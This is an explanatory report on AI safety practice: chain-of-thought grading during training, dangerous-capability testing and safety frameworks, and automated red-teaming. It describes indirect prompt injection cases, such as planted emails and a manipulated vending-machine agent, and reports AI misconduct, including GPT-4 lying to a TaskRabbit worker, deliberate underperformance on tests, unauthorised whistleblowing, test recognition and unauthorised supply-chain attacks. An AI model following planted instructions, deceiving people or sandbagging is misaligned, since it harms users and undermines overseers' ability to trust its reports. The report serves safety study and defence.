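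Redwood Research guessed that different teams had built the training tasks and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimated that reading 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have revealed the 8% error in a few hours. A developer could also change only the reasoning in a sample and see whether the reward changes. Redwood acknowledged that protecting readable reasoning had not been a top priority for Anthropic, because the company relied little on such reasoning in its case that the models were safe.

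The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built a system to detect this kind of mistake, ran it on past training runs and found that some of its own graders had seen the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. The fact that other developers haven't reported the problem is therefore weak evidence that they have avoided it.

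OpenAI concluded that mistakenly showing the model's reasoning to graders during training had probably done little harm. It had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the company's measure of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training without the error and got the same result on that measure.

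Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the error. The remaining doubt was about rare but important statements. If the model mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those attempts, that would be about 15 in every million attempts overall. This is too few to show up in OpenAI's averages, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning it. (The review gives a share ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Redwood Research considered some suppression of this kind plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%.

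It could not rule out the possibility because frontier training runs are so large. Even a tiny fraction of one may involve more reinforcement learning than most published experiments on the subject, though the corrected figure weakens this argument. OpenAI ran its own experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning, nearly all with more affected samples than any of the released models had. The grading did not substantially change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood Research found this convincing for those properties, but thought that a model's willingness to mention bad intentions might change at a different rate.

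### Correct steps and stated intentions

Scoring steps for correctness and penalising stated intentions both put pressure on the chain of thought, but in different ways. If a scorer marks down an invalid line of algebra, the model can improve its score by writing a valid one, which also helps it solve the problem. The model can avoid a penalty for mentioning a shortcut either by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it. When the shortcut still earns a reward for the result, not mentioning it earns more reward than giving it up. Google's run fits this explanation, and it gives no reason to think that marking algebra would have had the same effect.

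The two still conflict to some extent. A model may learn to write steps that look correct to the scorer, as DeepSeek complained. Uesato and colleagues had cautioned that written steps need not represent the computation inside the network. A scorer that rewards only clean, correct steps might also discourage a model from writing guesses, doubts and false starts, which are useful to anyone monitoring it. Nobody in these studies measured this effect directly.

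Developers can avoid much of the conflict by scoring only what the model submits. In the 2022 and 2023 experiments, the reasoning steps were the answer, but current reasoning models usually write a long chain of thought and then a separate answer. A developer can check every line of the final proof, as DeepSeek's verifier does, without scoring the chain of thought.

The separation is imperfect because training on answers can also change how a model reasons. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, mainly because they don't distinguish sharply between thinking and answering, so pressure on their answers also affects their reasoning. If he is right, the accidental exposures were a minor cause. Models can also pick up habits from training on earlier models' outputs. Some models can control what their reasoning shows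 when told to, and developers may not notice this ability for a while. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at this, but that the test for it did not exist when Google released the model.

Ought's safety argument relied on dividing work among components that people understood, each with little hidden computation, rather than on scoring a chain of thought. A single large network that writes out its reasoning never met that condition, so giving up step rewards reduced safety less than it might seem. But developers now train their reasoning models largely on outcomes, an approach Ought had warned that capable systems would learn to game. To notice when that happens, developers depend on the models' reasoning, which they do not reward.

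## How did dangerous capability testing become part of release?

Outside researchers tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities in 2022 and 2023, before their public release. By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had policies that tied such tests to safeguards. Since 2025, the results have affected which safeguards a model gets and who may use it, but the tests have become worse at showing that a model is safe.

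Companies usually learn about a product's dangers from experience. OpenAI, for example, discovered how sycophantic its GPT-4o update was after releasing it, and then withdrew it. That approach fails if the first serious misuse of a model is a biological attack, or if the developer has published the model's weights and cannot recall them. Beth Barnes led the tests of GPT-4 and Claude at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, she said she wanted someone to check whether potentially very dangerous systems were safe before companies built them, "and certainly before they're given access to the internet".

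Testers measure what a model can do even if it normally refuses, because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be able to. A user might bypass the refusal, or a thief might steal the model and train the refusal away. Developers use other tests to examine a model's aims.

### From a threat to a decision

A test starts with a threat model, an account of how the harm would happen. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes how the company developed one for hacking. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each had required attackers to discover advanced software flaws, carry out an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. The company rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes an existing bottleneck to larger attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably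 well-defended targets.

OpenAI then tested those skills with problems from professional hacking competitions, a public set of real flaws in web applications, and 15 scenarios in simulated computer networks. In one scenario, the model has to break into a web application, steal valid login details and change the network's access rules to move further in.

Next, testers try to draw out everything the model can do, a step called elicitation. For the competition problems, OpenAI gave the model a Linux computer with standard hacking tools installed. OpenAI counted a network scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. For the web applications, it measured how often a single attempt worked, because an attacker who keeps failing is more likely to be noticed.

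A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same test. For biology, OpenAI asked scientists to write out 52 laboratory procedures they had used and to invent errors for a model to diagnose. Twelve other experts with PhDs took the same test, and OpenAI used their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as a rough threshold. These comparisons can give mixed results. GPT-5.4 Thinking beat the median expert on a set of virology questions but did worse than experts on questions about published laboratory procedures.

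The last steps are to compare the results with a threshold and act on them. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 11 of the 15 network scenarios and met all of OpenAI's "canary" thresholds, which are necessary but not sufficient for High capability. They are not sufficient partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might interrupt an attack and had fewer distractions than real ones. OpenAI was not certain that the model had High capability but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High and added the safeguards it had prepared for that level.

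### Why a low score can mislead

Suppose a test has 20 hacking problems, and the developer will add safeguards if a model can solve half of them. The testers give the model one attempt at each problem, and it solves three, or 15%. This looks reassuring. But suppose the model has a 15% chance of solving each problem every time it tries. An attacker who can make 12 attempts, and can see when one has worked, would solve a given problem with probability

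1 − (1 − 0.15)¹² = 0.86

That is about 17 of the 20 problems, far above the threshold. A model that always solves three of the problems and never solves the others would also score 15%, but extra attempts would not raise its score. Testers have to repeat the test to tell the two models apart.

Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy in October 2024 and acknowledged that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason before answering. It thought the risk of substantially underestimating the model's capabilities was low. The policy had also called for a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in effective computing power, but Anthropic could not confidently predict the effects of such an increase, so it relied on rough estimates.

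Refusals can lower a score too. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Thinking a multiple-choice test on the unwritten, hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. The model scored above the experts' 80% if OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, and below it otherwise. A model might also hold back on purpose. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that the model's accuracy on one test fell by six percentage points when a low score would serve a goal it had. Apollo found no deliberate underperformance when the model had no such goal.

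Even good elicitation sets only a lower bound on a model's abilities, as OpenAI acknowledged, because someone may later find a better prompt or train the model further. Passing a test is therefore stronger evidence that a model has an ability than failing it is evidence that the model lacks one.

### ARC's first tests

People proposed testing AI systems for signs of danger before there were language models worth testing this way. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed "tripwires", diagnostic tests that would shut a system down if they detected dangerous activity. ARC later turned the general idea into a test of a commercial model.

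ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 or Claude could acquire money and computing power, copy itself to new servers and avoid being shut down. Its researchers put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. They asked the model for a plan, then went through it one step at a time, running the model's commands and showing it the results. When it failed, they sometimes corrected the mistake to see how close it had come to succeeding.

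In one test, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. A worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. An ARC employee supervised the exchange and relayed the messages.

ARC found that the models could manage several of the parts, including simple web browsing and getting people to do things, but could not reliably put them together. OpenAI reported the result in the system card it published with GPT-4 in March 2023, which makes this the first documented production use of a dangerous capability test. The test was limited because ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for the task) and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. ARC's staff called the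 testing insufficient and presented it partly as practice in running such tests and working with developers before a model was dangerous enough for the result to matter.

Two months later, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). The group included researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. They argued that developers should test whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether it is inclined to use them, and should use the results in decisions about training, release and security. The most complete public case for the method therefore appeared after its first use, and some of the same organisations were involved in both.

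### Policies that tie results to safeguards

The GPT-4 tests came with no published rule about what OpenAI would do if the model passed. Safety frameworks were meant to supply one. Holden Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, worked on the idea in 2023 with ARC's testing team, which later became a separate organisation, METR. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that one goal was to create "forcing functions". If a company's policy barred it from training a model with certain abilities until certain protections were in place, its staff would have a reason to build those protections quickly.

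Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Under it, the company was to introduce stricter safeguards, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), if a model exceeded a given level of ability. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, for models that existed or were close at the time, and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It had hoped that competitors would copy this approach, and OpenAI did so with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, as did Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

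All three companies have since revised their frameworks. OpenAI was still using its framework to classify models in 2026, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to Anthropic, its policy was at version 3.4 at the start of December 2026. The promises in that version are weaker than those in the first.

### Government testers and legal duties

In late 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute for testing AI, now called the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both gained access to OpenAI's models through voluntary agreements, which the company described in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). By then CAISI had been evaluating the models' abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology for more than a year.

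The institutes also test safeguards. OpenAI gave the British institute versions of its models with some protections removed, unreleased versions of its safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed its products and retrained some of its filters in response. CAISI found a way to take control of the computer that ChatGPT Agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability within one business day.

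In late 2026, this kind of scrutiny still depended largely on developers' consent in the United States. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants federal law to require testing, auditing and "embedded evaluators", who are outside testers with access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators and that a White House accord has recommended similar steps to the industry.

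Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce the most serious risks. A code of practice sets out one way to comply, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they judge dangerous abilities, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. It sets no particular test or pass mark, so developers still largely decide what level of dangerous ability is unacceptable.

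Anthropic (2026) says voluntary policies like its own helped shape these rules and New York's RAISE Act. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a continuing debate in Washington over whether federal law should override state law, so California's law may not last in its present form.

### Releases that changed

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 crossed it. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that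 scan requests and answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic reports that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its policy, the effect Karnofsky had hoped for.

OpenAI reasoned similarly about hacking. It had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in this area, and in March 2026 GPT-5.4 Thinking became its first general-purpose model with the safeguards for that level. At both companies, the results affected the conditions of public release but did not prevent it.

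In 2026, Anthropic restricted access more severely because of its models' hacking ability. At first, it did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Mythos*, a public release would have given anyone with a credit card previously unknown ways to break into nearly all important software. In June, the company offered one new model in two versions, described in its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, but a less capable model answered questions on some sensitive topics. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes for harmless questions. Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run important infrastructure.

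Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply to use Mythos 5.2, while everyone else would get the same underlying model, released as Fable 5.2 with strong safeguards.

This is the clearest case of a company restricting who may use a model because of its dangerous abilities. The main thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems, and automated research. The restriction therefore seems to have come more from the company's judgement about hacking than from a limit it had set in advance.

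Testing before release also missed a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls after it was discovered. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had returned and that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

Anthropic has since slowed down in other ways. Eadicicco (2026) reported in late November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. It had also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz reports that Anthropic did this mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no security incident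 had prompted it. The postponement is therefore weaker evidence for the influence of tests than the restrictions on Mythos.

### What the reports leave out

Outsiders can check a developer's reasoning only if the developer reports enough about its tests, and the reports have been uneven. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argued that developers should test every model both with and without its safeguards, which few companies had reported doing. Testing without safeguards shows what someone who stole or successfully jailbroke the model would gain, while testing with them shows what an ordinary user can get.

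For Gemini 1.5, Google reported dangerous capability tests only with the safeguards on, although customers could remove them by fine-tuning the model. Anthropic reported tests only on a "low-refusal" version of its models and did not explain how often that version refused. Meta publicly described its weapons tests for Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, and DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of such tests for the models that Bowen and colleagues examined. OpenAI's reporting was the best of the group and included a detailed comparison for o1.

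Critics also say that companies publish strong scores and then call the model safe without explaining how the scores support that conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes the biology and hacking evaluations in particular, and adds that poor elicitation leads companies to underestimate their models.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.4 Thinking defines the level of hacking ability that counts as dangerous, explains what each test leaves out, and does not use the scores to argue that the model falls below that level. It also includes results from Irregular, an outside security company, which found that the model could solve 5 of 11 long attack scenarios, compared with one for GPT-5.2. But the developer still chooses which tests to run and how much to publish. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment by GovAI of that policy's 2026 rewrite, welcomes the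 regular risk reports the rewrite introduced but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### Thresholds that move

Critics can also object that a company is not really bound by a limit it can rewrite as its models get close. They can point to May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic described this as a minor revision. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons that May. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to that threshold and to the one for automated AI research.

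The February rewrite was the most important. Before it, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Some of the protections Anthropic had planned for higher levels may also be beyond any single company. It cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". GovAI thought it was better for Anthropic to admit such limits than to keep promises it would not follow, but worried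 that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

These are good reasons for changing the policy, but accepting them means accepting much of the objection. The original commitments were supposed to matter most for future systems more dangerous than those of 2023. Anthropic met them at ASL-3, where the safeguards were manageable, and replaced them before its models reached the levels where compliance would have been hardest.

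### Tests that models outgrow

A dangerous capability test can reassure developers only if their models fail it. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. However, passing did not show that the risk was high, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials are so slow that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

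Other tests have had similar problems. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without refusals scored in the range Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. METR has had to add longer tasks to its tests as models improved.

Some tests are still hard for current models. OpenAI has a set of 20 problems that each delayed one of its major projects by at least a day, and in March 2026 its highest-scoring model solved about 8% of them. The company used this and other results to rule out High capability in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

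Developers can write harder tests, and they can add safeguards when they cannot rule out a danger. Adding safeguards protects users even when a test is inconclusive, but it persuades fewer people outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince competitors and governments to act, but found that its uncertainty weakened the case. More realistic tests can also cause damage, as several did in 2026 when models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. This is a reason to isolate tests better rather than to stop running them.

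The difficulty is greatest for AI research. Anthropic's threshold for this capability is met if models could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Doubling means fitting two years' progress into one. If a normal year's progress matched the gain from a ninefold increase in scale, a year at double the pace would match the gain from an 81-fold increase. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the version of the threshold then in force, but warned that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective.

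On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this decision on the future models it expected and how fast its work was advancing, not on the performance of existing models. A day earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected doublings as well as observed ones. The decision also weakens the suspicion that developers will always move a threshold to avoid crossing it, since Anthropic declared the threshold crossed before its released models had clearly met it.

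## How did language models come to red-team other models before release?

Developers also red-team their models before release, looking for inputs that make them misbehave. At first people did this by hand, which was slow, and a public chatbot receives far more kinds of input than a team can think of. In February 2022, researchers at DeepMind proposed having a language model write the attacks. OpenAI was using automated red teaming by November 2024 at the latest, and Google and Anthropic described their own versions in 2025. Some of these tools test whether an outsider can manipulate a model, while others look for bad conduct by the model itself, such as deceiving its user. Judging by published figures, developers have used far more computing power on resisting outsiders.

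### Half a million questions for a chatbot

In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users got it to send racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the one that worked. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, set out to find such oversights before the public does, using a loop:

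1. An attacker model writes a test input.
2. The target model replies.
3. A judge, usually another model, scores how harmful the reply is.
4. The developer uses the scores to improve the attacker, and the loop starts again.

The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher was also the attacker, and a much smaller version of it, trained to recognise offensive replies, was the judge.

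The simplest way to generate tests was to have Gopher continue a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote 500,000 different questions, and the judge marked 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive. The researchers then used these results to produce harder questions in three ways. They put earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. They also trained the attacker to imitate successful questions. Finally, they trained it by reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward, and over 40% of the replies were then offensive. But this attacker's questions were repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible", because the chatbot often answered badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it.

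The automated tests found things that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most closely associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in an existing set of conversations in which paid testers had tried to provoke a chatbot. The method also worked with much simpler automated checks, such as a program that searched for phone numbers. It found them in 3,206 of 100,000 replies to questions asking for one, including a hospital's number that the chatbot gave as its own. Some failures also pointed to possible fixes. The chatbot kept telling an offensive joke that appeared 546 times in its training data, so a developer could delete it before training the next model.

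The loop can find only the failures its judge detects, so a loop that uses a hate speech classifier will miss misinformation. Perez and colleagues also pointed out that a developer has to defend against every attack, because an outside attacker needs to succeed only once. But the developer can test before outsiders attack, and can run as many tests as it can pay for.

The main text of the paper covers harms from chatbots of its time: offensive language, leaked training data, misused contact details and bias against groups of people. It cites surveys of other possible harms, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but does not discuss hidden misaligned goals. Perez and colleagues made the connection to future systems in a blog post published the same day, writing that the approach could also find "other, hypothesized harms from advanced machine learning systems". Their examples were inner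 misalignment, where training leaves a model with a different goal from the one its developers intended, and failures in objective robustness, where a model competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. Geoffrey Irving, who had helped propose debate, supervised the project, so the interest in future systems was probably real. But it was a secondary reason for the work, and the case for red teaming by language models did not depend on it.

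### Why an attacker repeats itself

The "invisible" questions are a typical result of rewarding an attacker only for success. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, explained the problem and proposed a remedy. In simplified form, their attacker is trained to maximise

*R*(*y*) − β log[π(*x*) / π₀(*x*)] − λ log π(*x*) + μ*N*(*x*)

Here *x* is the test the attacker writes, *y* is the target's reply, and *R* is the judge's score for how harmful the reply is. The second term is the drift penalty used in RLHF. The third rewards the attacker for being less predictable. *N* is novelty, which increases as a test differs more from the attacker's earlier tests in wording or meaning. The weights β, λ and μ set how much each term matters.

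With only the first two terms, an attacker that has found one successful question earns the full reward each time it repeats that question, so it gains nothing by looking for another. Suppose question A scores 0.9 for harm but is nearly identical to an earlier question, so its novelty is 0.05. Question B scores 0.6 for harm and 0.8 for novelty. If the other terms are equal and μ is zero, A earns more. If μ is 0.5, A earns 0.925 and B earns 1.0, so the attacker is rewarded for exploring.

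Two simpler remedies worked less well. A stronger drift penalty makes the questions more varied, but it also keeps the attacker close to the original model, which may not be good at attacking. Rewarding unpredictability alone can leave the attacker cycling through a few different questions it has already asked. With the novelty term, the attacker found a wider range of successful tests without becoming less effective. It also drew toxic replies from a Llama 2 model that had already been through extensive RLHF.

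*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) splits automated red-teaming into two steps. First, a language model produces a long list of goals an attacker might have, each with a yes-or-no question for judging whether an attack achieved it. A second model then learns to achieve these goals, making several attempts at each and receiving a higher reward for using different tactics each time. To compare tactics, the researchers remove the part of each attack's numerical representation that reflects its subject, since otherwise the same tactic applied to a new topic could count as a different one.

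They also multiplied the rewards for success and variety instead of adding them, so an attack that always works earns very little if it is a repeat. In the example above, A would earn 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and B would earn 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were smaller models without safety training, because a safety-trained model might refuse to attack. An attacker trained only for success got an unsafe reply 96% of the time but scored 0.02 for variety. A model that was merely prompted to attack succeeded 1% of the time and scored 0.24 for variety. The full method succeeded 79% of the time and scored 0.14 for variety.

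These figures overstate how controllable the method was. Half of the reward for success came from a general filter for unsafe content and half from achieving the particular goal. The attacker mostly learned to earn the filter's half, and achieved its assigned goal only 3% of the time. Beutel and colleagues also warned that an attacker can score well by fooling the judge, which reveals a weakness in the judge rather than in the target.

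### From hired testers to automated attacks

Human red teaming was already established when this research began. OpenAI brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022. That August, Anthropic released 38,961 attacks written by people and reported that models trained with RLHF became harder to red-team as they grew. The next step came in December 2022, when Perez, who had moved to Anthropic, and others there used language models to write large sets of questions about a model's own tendencies, such as whether it would say it wanted to avoid being shut down.

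In *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, published in November 2024 with Beutel and colleagues' paper, OpenAI said it used manual, automated and mixed methods to test new systems. It did not say which models it had tested with automated attacks or when it had started, so the method could have entered production before that date. OpenAI expected people to remain useful for finding new kinds of problem, with automation producing many more examples of each. It also warned that as models become more capable, people will need more expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

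Google's reports show a similar change. *Gemini* (2023) describes testers simulating realistic attacks on the first Gemini models, along with structured tests that drew on medical expertise, fact-checking and people's lived experience. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports extensive use of automated red teaming, set up as a game between attacker models and the target model, and cites Perez and colleagues' paper as a source for the method.

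Google also built automated attacks for a newer problem, indirect prompt injection. An AI agent that reads email or web pages may follow instructions that somebody has planted there as if they came from its user. For example, a person might ask Gemini to summarise their unread messages, and one message might contain an instruction to forward the others to a stranger. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, explained why ordinary safety tests miss this. Forwarding an email is acceptable in itself, so a model that never writes anything harmful could still follow the planted instruction.

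Google continuously runs a set of such attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini, and used the results to train Gemini 2.5. In tests on 500 new scenarios, the best attack found by each of three methods got private information out of Gemini 2.5 Pro between 31% and 64% of the time, compared with 88% to 99% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tests left out the safeguards that Google's products add around the model, so the rates for real users should be lower. Still, a single planted message that works in a third of cases would be a serious weakness, and Shi and colleagues did not expect training alone to remove it.

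They also learned that more capable models were sometimes easier to attack, because those models were better at following instructions, including an attacker's. Many defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks failed once the attacks were adjusted to them, so a developer that keeps testing a defence against old attacks will overestimate how well it works.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes the largest known use of a language model to red-team others. OpenAI trained the model, also called GPT-Red, to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection, and keeps it inside the company.

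OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and defenders learn at the same time. Each scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as the text of an email, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when the attack succeeds. The defending models earn a reward for resisting the attack while still completing the user's task, so they cannot do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. In 2022, Perez and colleagues had suggested training the attacker and target together as a direction for future research.

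OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios that differed from its training scenarios. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, while the humans did in 13%. The result does not show that GPT-Red understands these systems better than an expert does, because GPT-5.1 was no longer a new model by then and a program can keep trying long after a person would give up. But that persistence is much of what a developer needs to find weaknesses in advance.

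In a more realistic test, GPT-Red attacked a working product, the AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation of it. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the machine's developer, Andon Labs.

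OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes to the model itself. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. OpenAI reports that the model lost no general ability and did not start refusing legitimate requests, which would mean little or no alignment tax. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped train every production model since GPT-5.3.

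The 0.05% figure probably makes GPT-5.6 look more robust than it is, because the test used GPT-Red, whose attacks had helped to train the model. GPT-Red can adjust its attacks as it goes, but its own training ended before GPT-5.6 was trained to resist it, so it was never trained to exploit that model's particular weaknesses. Given what Google found about defences and adjusted attacks, a newly trained attacker would be a harder test.

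### Auditing a model's own conduct

GPT-Red tests whether an outsider can turn a model against its user. Anthropic's auditing agents look for things a model does wrong when no outsider is manipulating it, which is closer to the future harms described in DeepMind's 2022 blog post. Anthropic used the agents in its system cards for Claude 4, in May 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that autumn. The agents examined whether the models tried to preserve themselves, reported wrongdoing on their own initiative, or identified the situation as a test.

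In October 2025, Anthropic released a version called Petri that anyone can use. A researcher describes a situation in a paragraph of ordinary language. An auditor model invents the details, plays the user, and makes up tools and the results they return. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores the finished conversations for qualities such as deception, flattery and power-seeking, and picks out the worst examples for a person to read. A test takes only minutes of a researcher's time with Petri, whereas building one by hand could require writing a fictional company's emails.

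In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 situations on 14 models from several developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic called the results "very provisional", since 111 situations leave out much. The conversations also showed a pattern that a single score for whistleblowing would have missed. When the auditor had models work in fictional organisations and discover apparent wrongdoing, some reported it to outsiders even when it was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspected that the models were following a familiar story more than weighing the harm.

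Before Petri's public release, the UK AI Security Institute used it to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute later made Petri a major part of its checks for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. To make the results more credible to other developers, Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds AI tests. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the transfer in May. The institute's red team now develops Petri jointly with Meridian.

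The two kinds of tool have received very different amounts of computing power. OpenAI trained GPT-Red on the scale of its largest post-training runs. Its system card for GPT-5.6 also reports an automatic search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. That search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about a month on a thousand such chips. By contrast, a full run of Petri's built-in situations takes "a few hours and a non-trivial API spend", according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. These figures come from different organisations, and training an attacker is not directly comparable with running one audit. Anthropic may also use much more computing power for its internal audits. But no developer has reported training an auditor to look for misconduct at a scale close to GPT-Red's.

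This is probably partly because attacks are easier to score. A program can check whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address, so an attacker can train on millions of clear results, whereas deciding whether a model was deceptive takes judgement. Companies also have an immediate commercial reason to stop strangers from stealing their customers' data.

Models can become more resistant to outside attackers without behaving better themselves. In September 2026, Britain's AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. These attacks tamper with software that other people's systems depend on.

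### Models that recognise a test

An audit is useful only if the model behaves as it would in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the leading score on Petri, but it often speculated that it was being tested, so the score might have reflected either better behaviour than other models or a greater tendency to recognise tests.

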